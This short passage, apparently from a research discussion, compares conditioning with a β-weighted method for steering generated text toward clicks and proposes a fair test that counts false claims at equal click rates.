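Conditioning looks safer as a default, because a developer has to take an extra step to make it favour the metric strongly. It isn't clear that it causes less harm for the same gain in clicks, since none of these studies compared the two methods at equal gains. A fair test would give both methods the same click records, adjust β and the guidance weight until readers clicked equally often on both sets of texts, and then count the false claims in each set.
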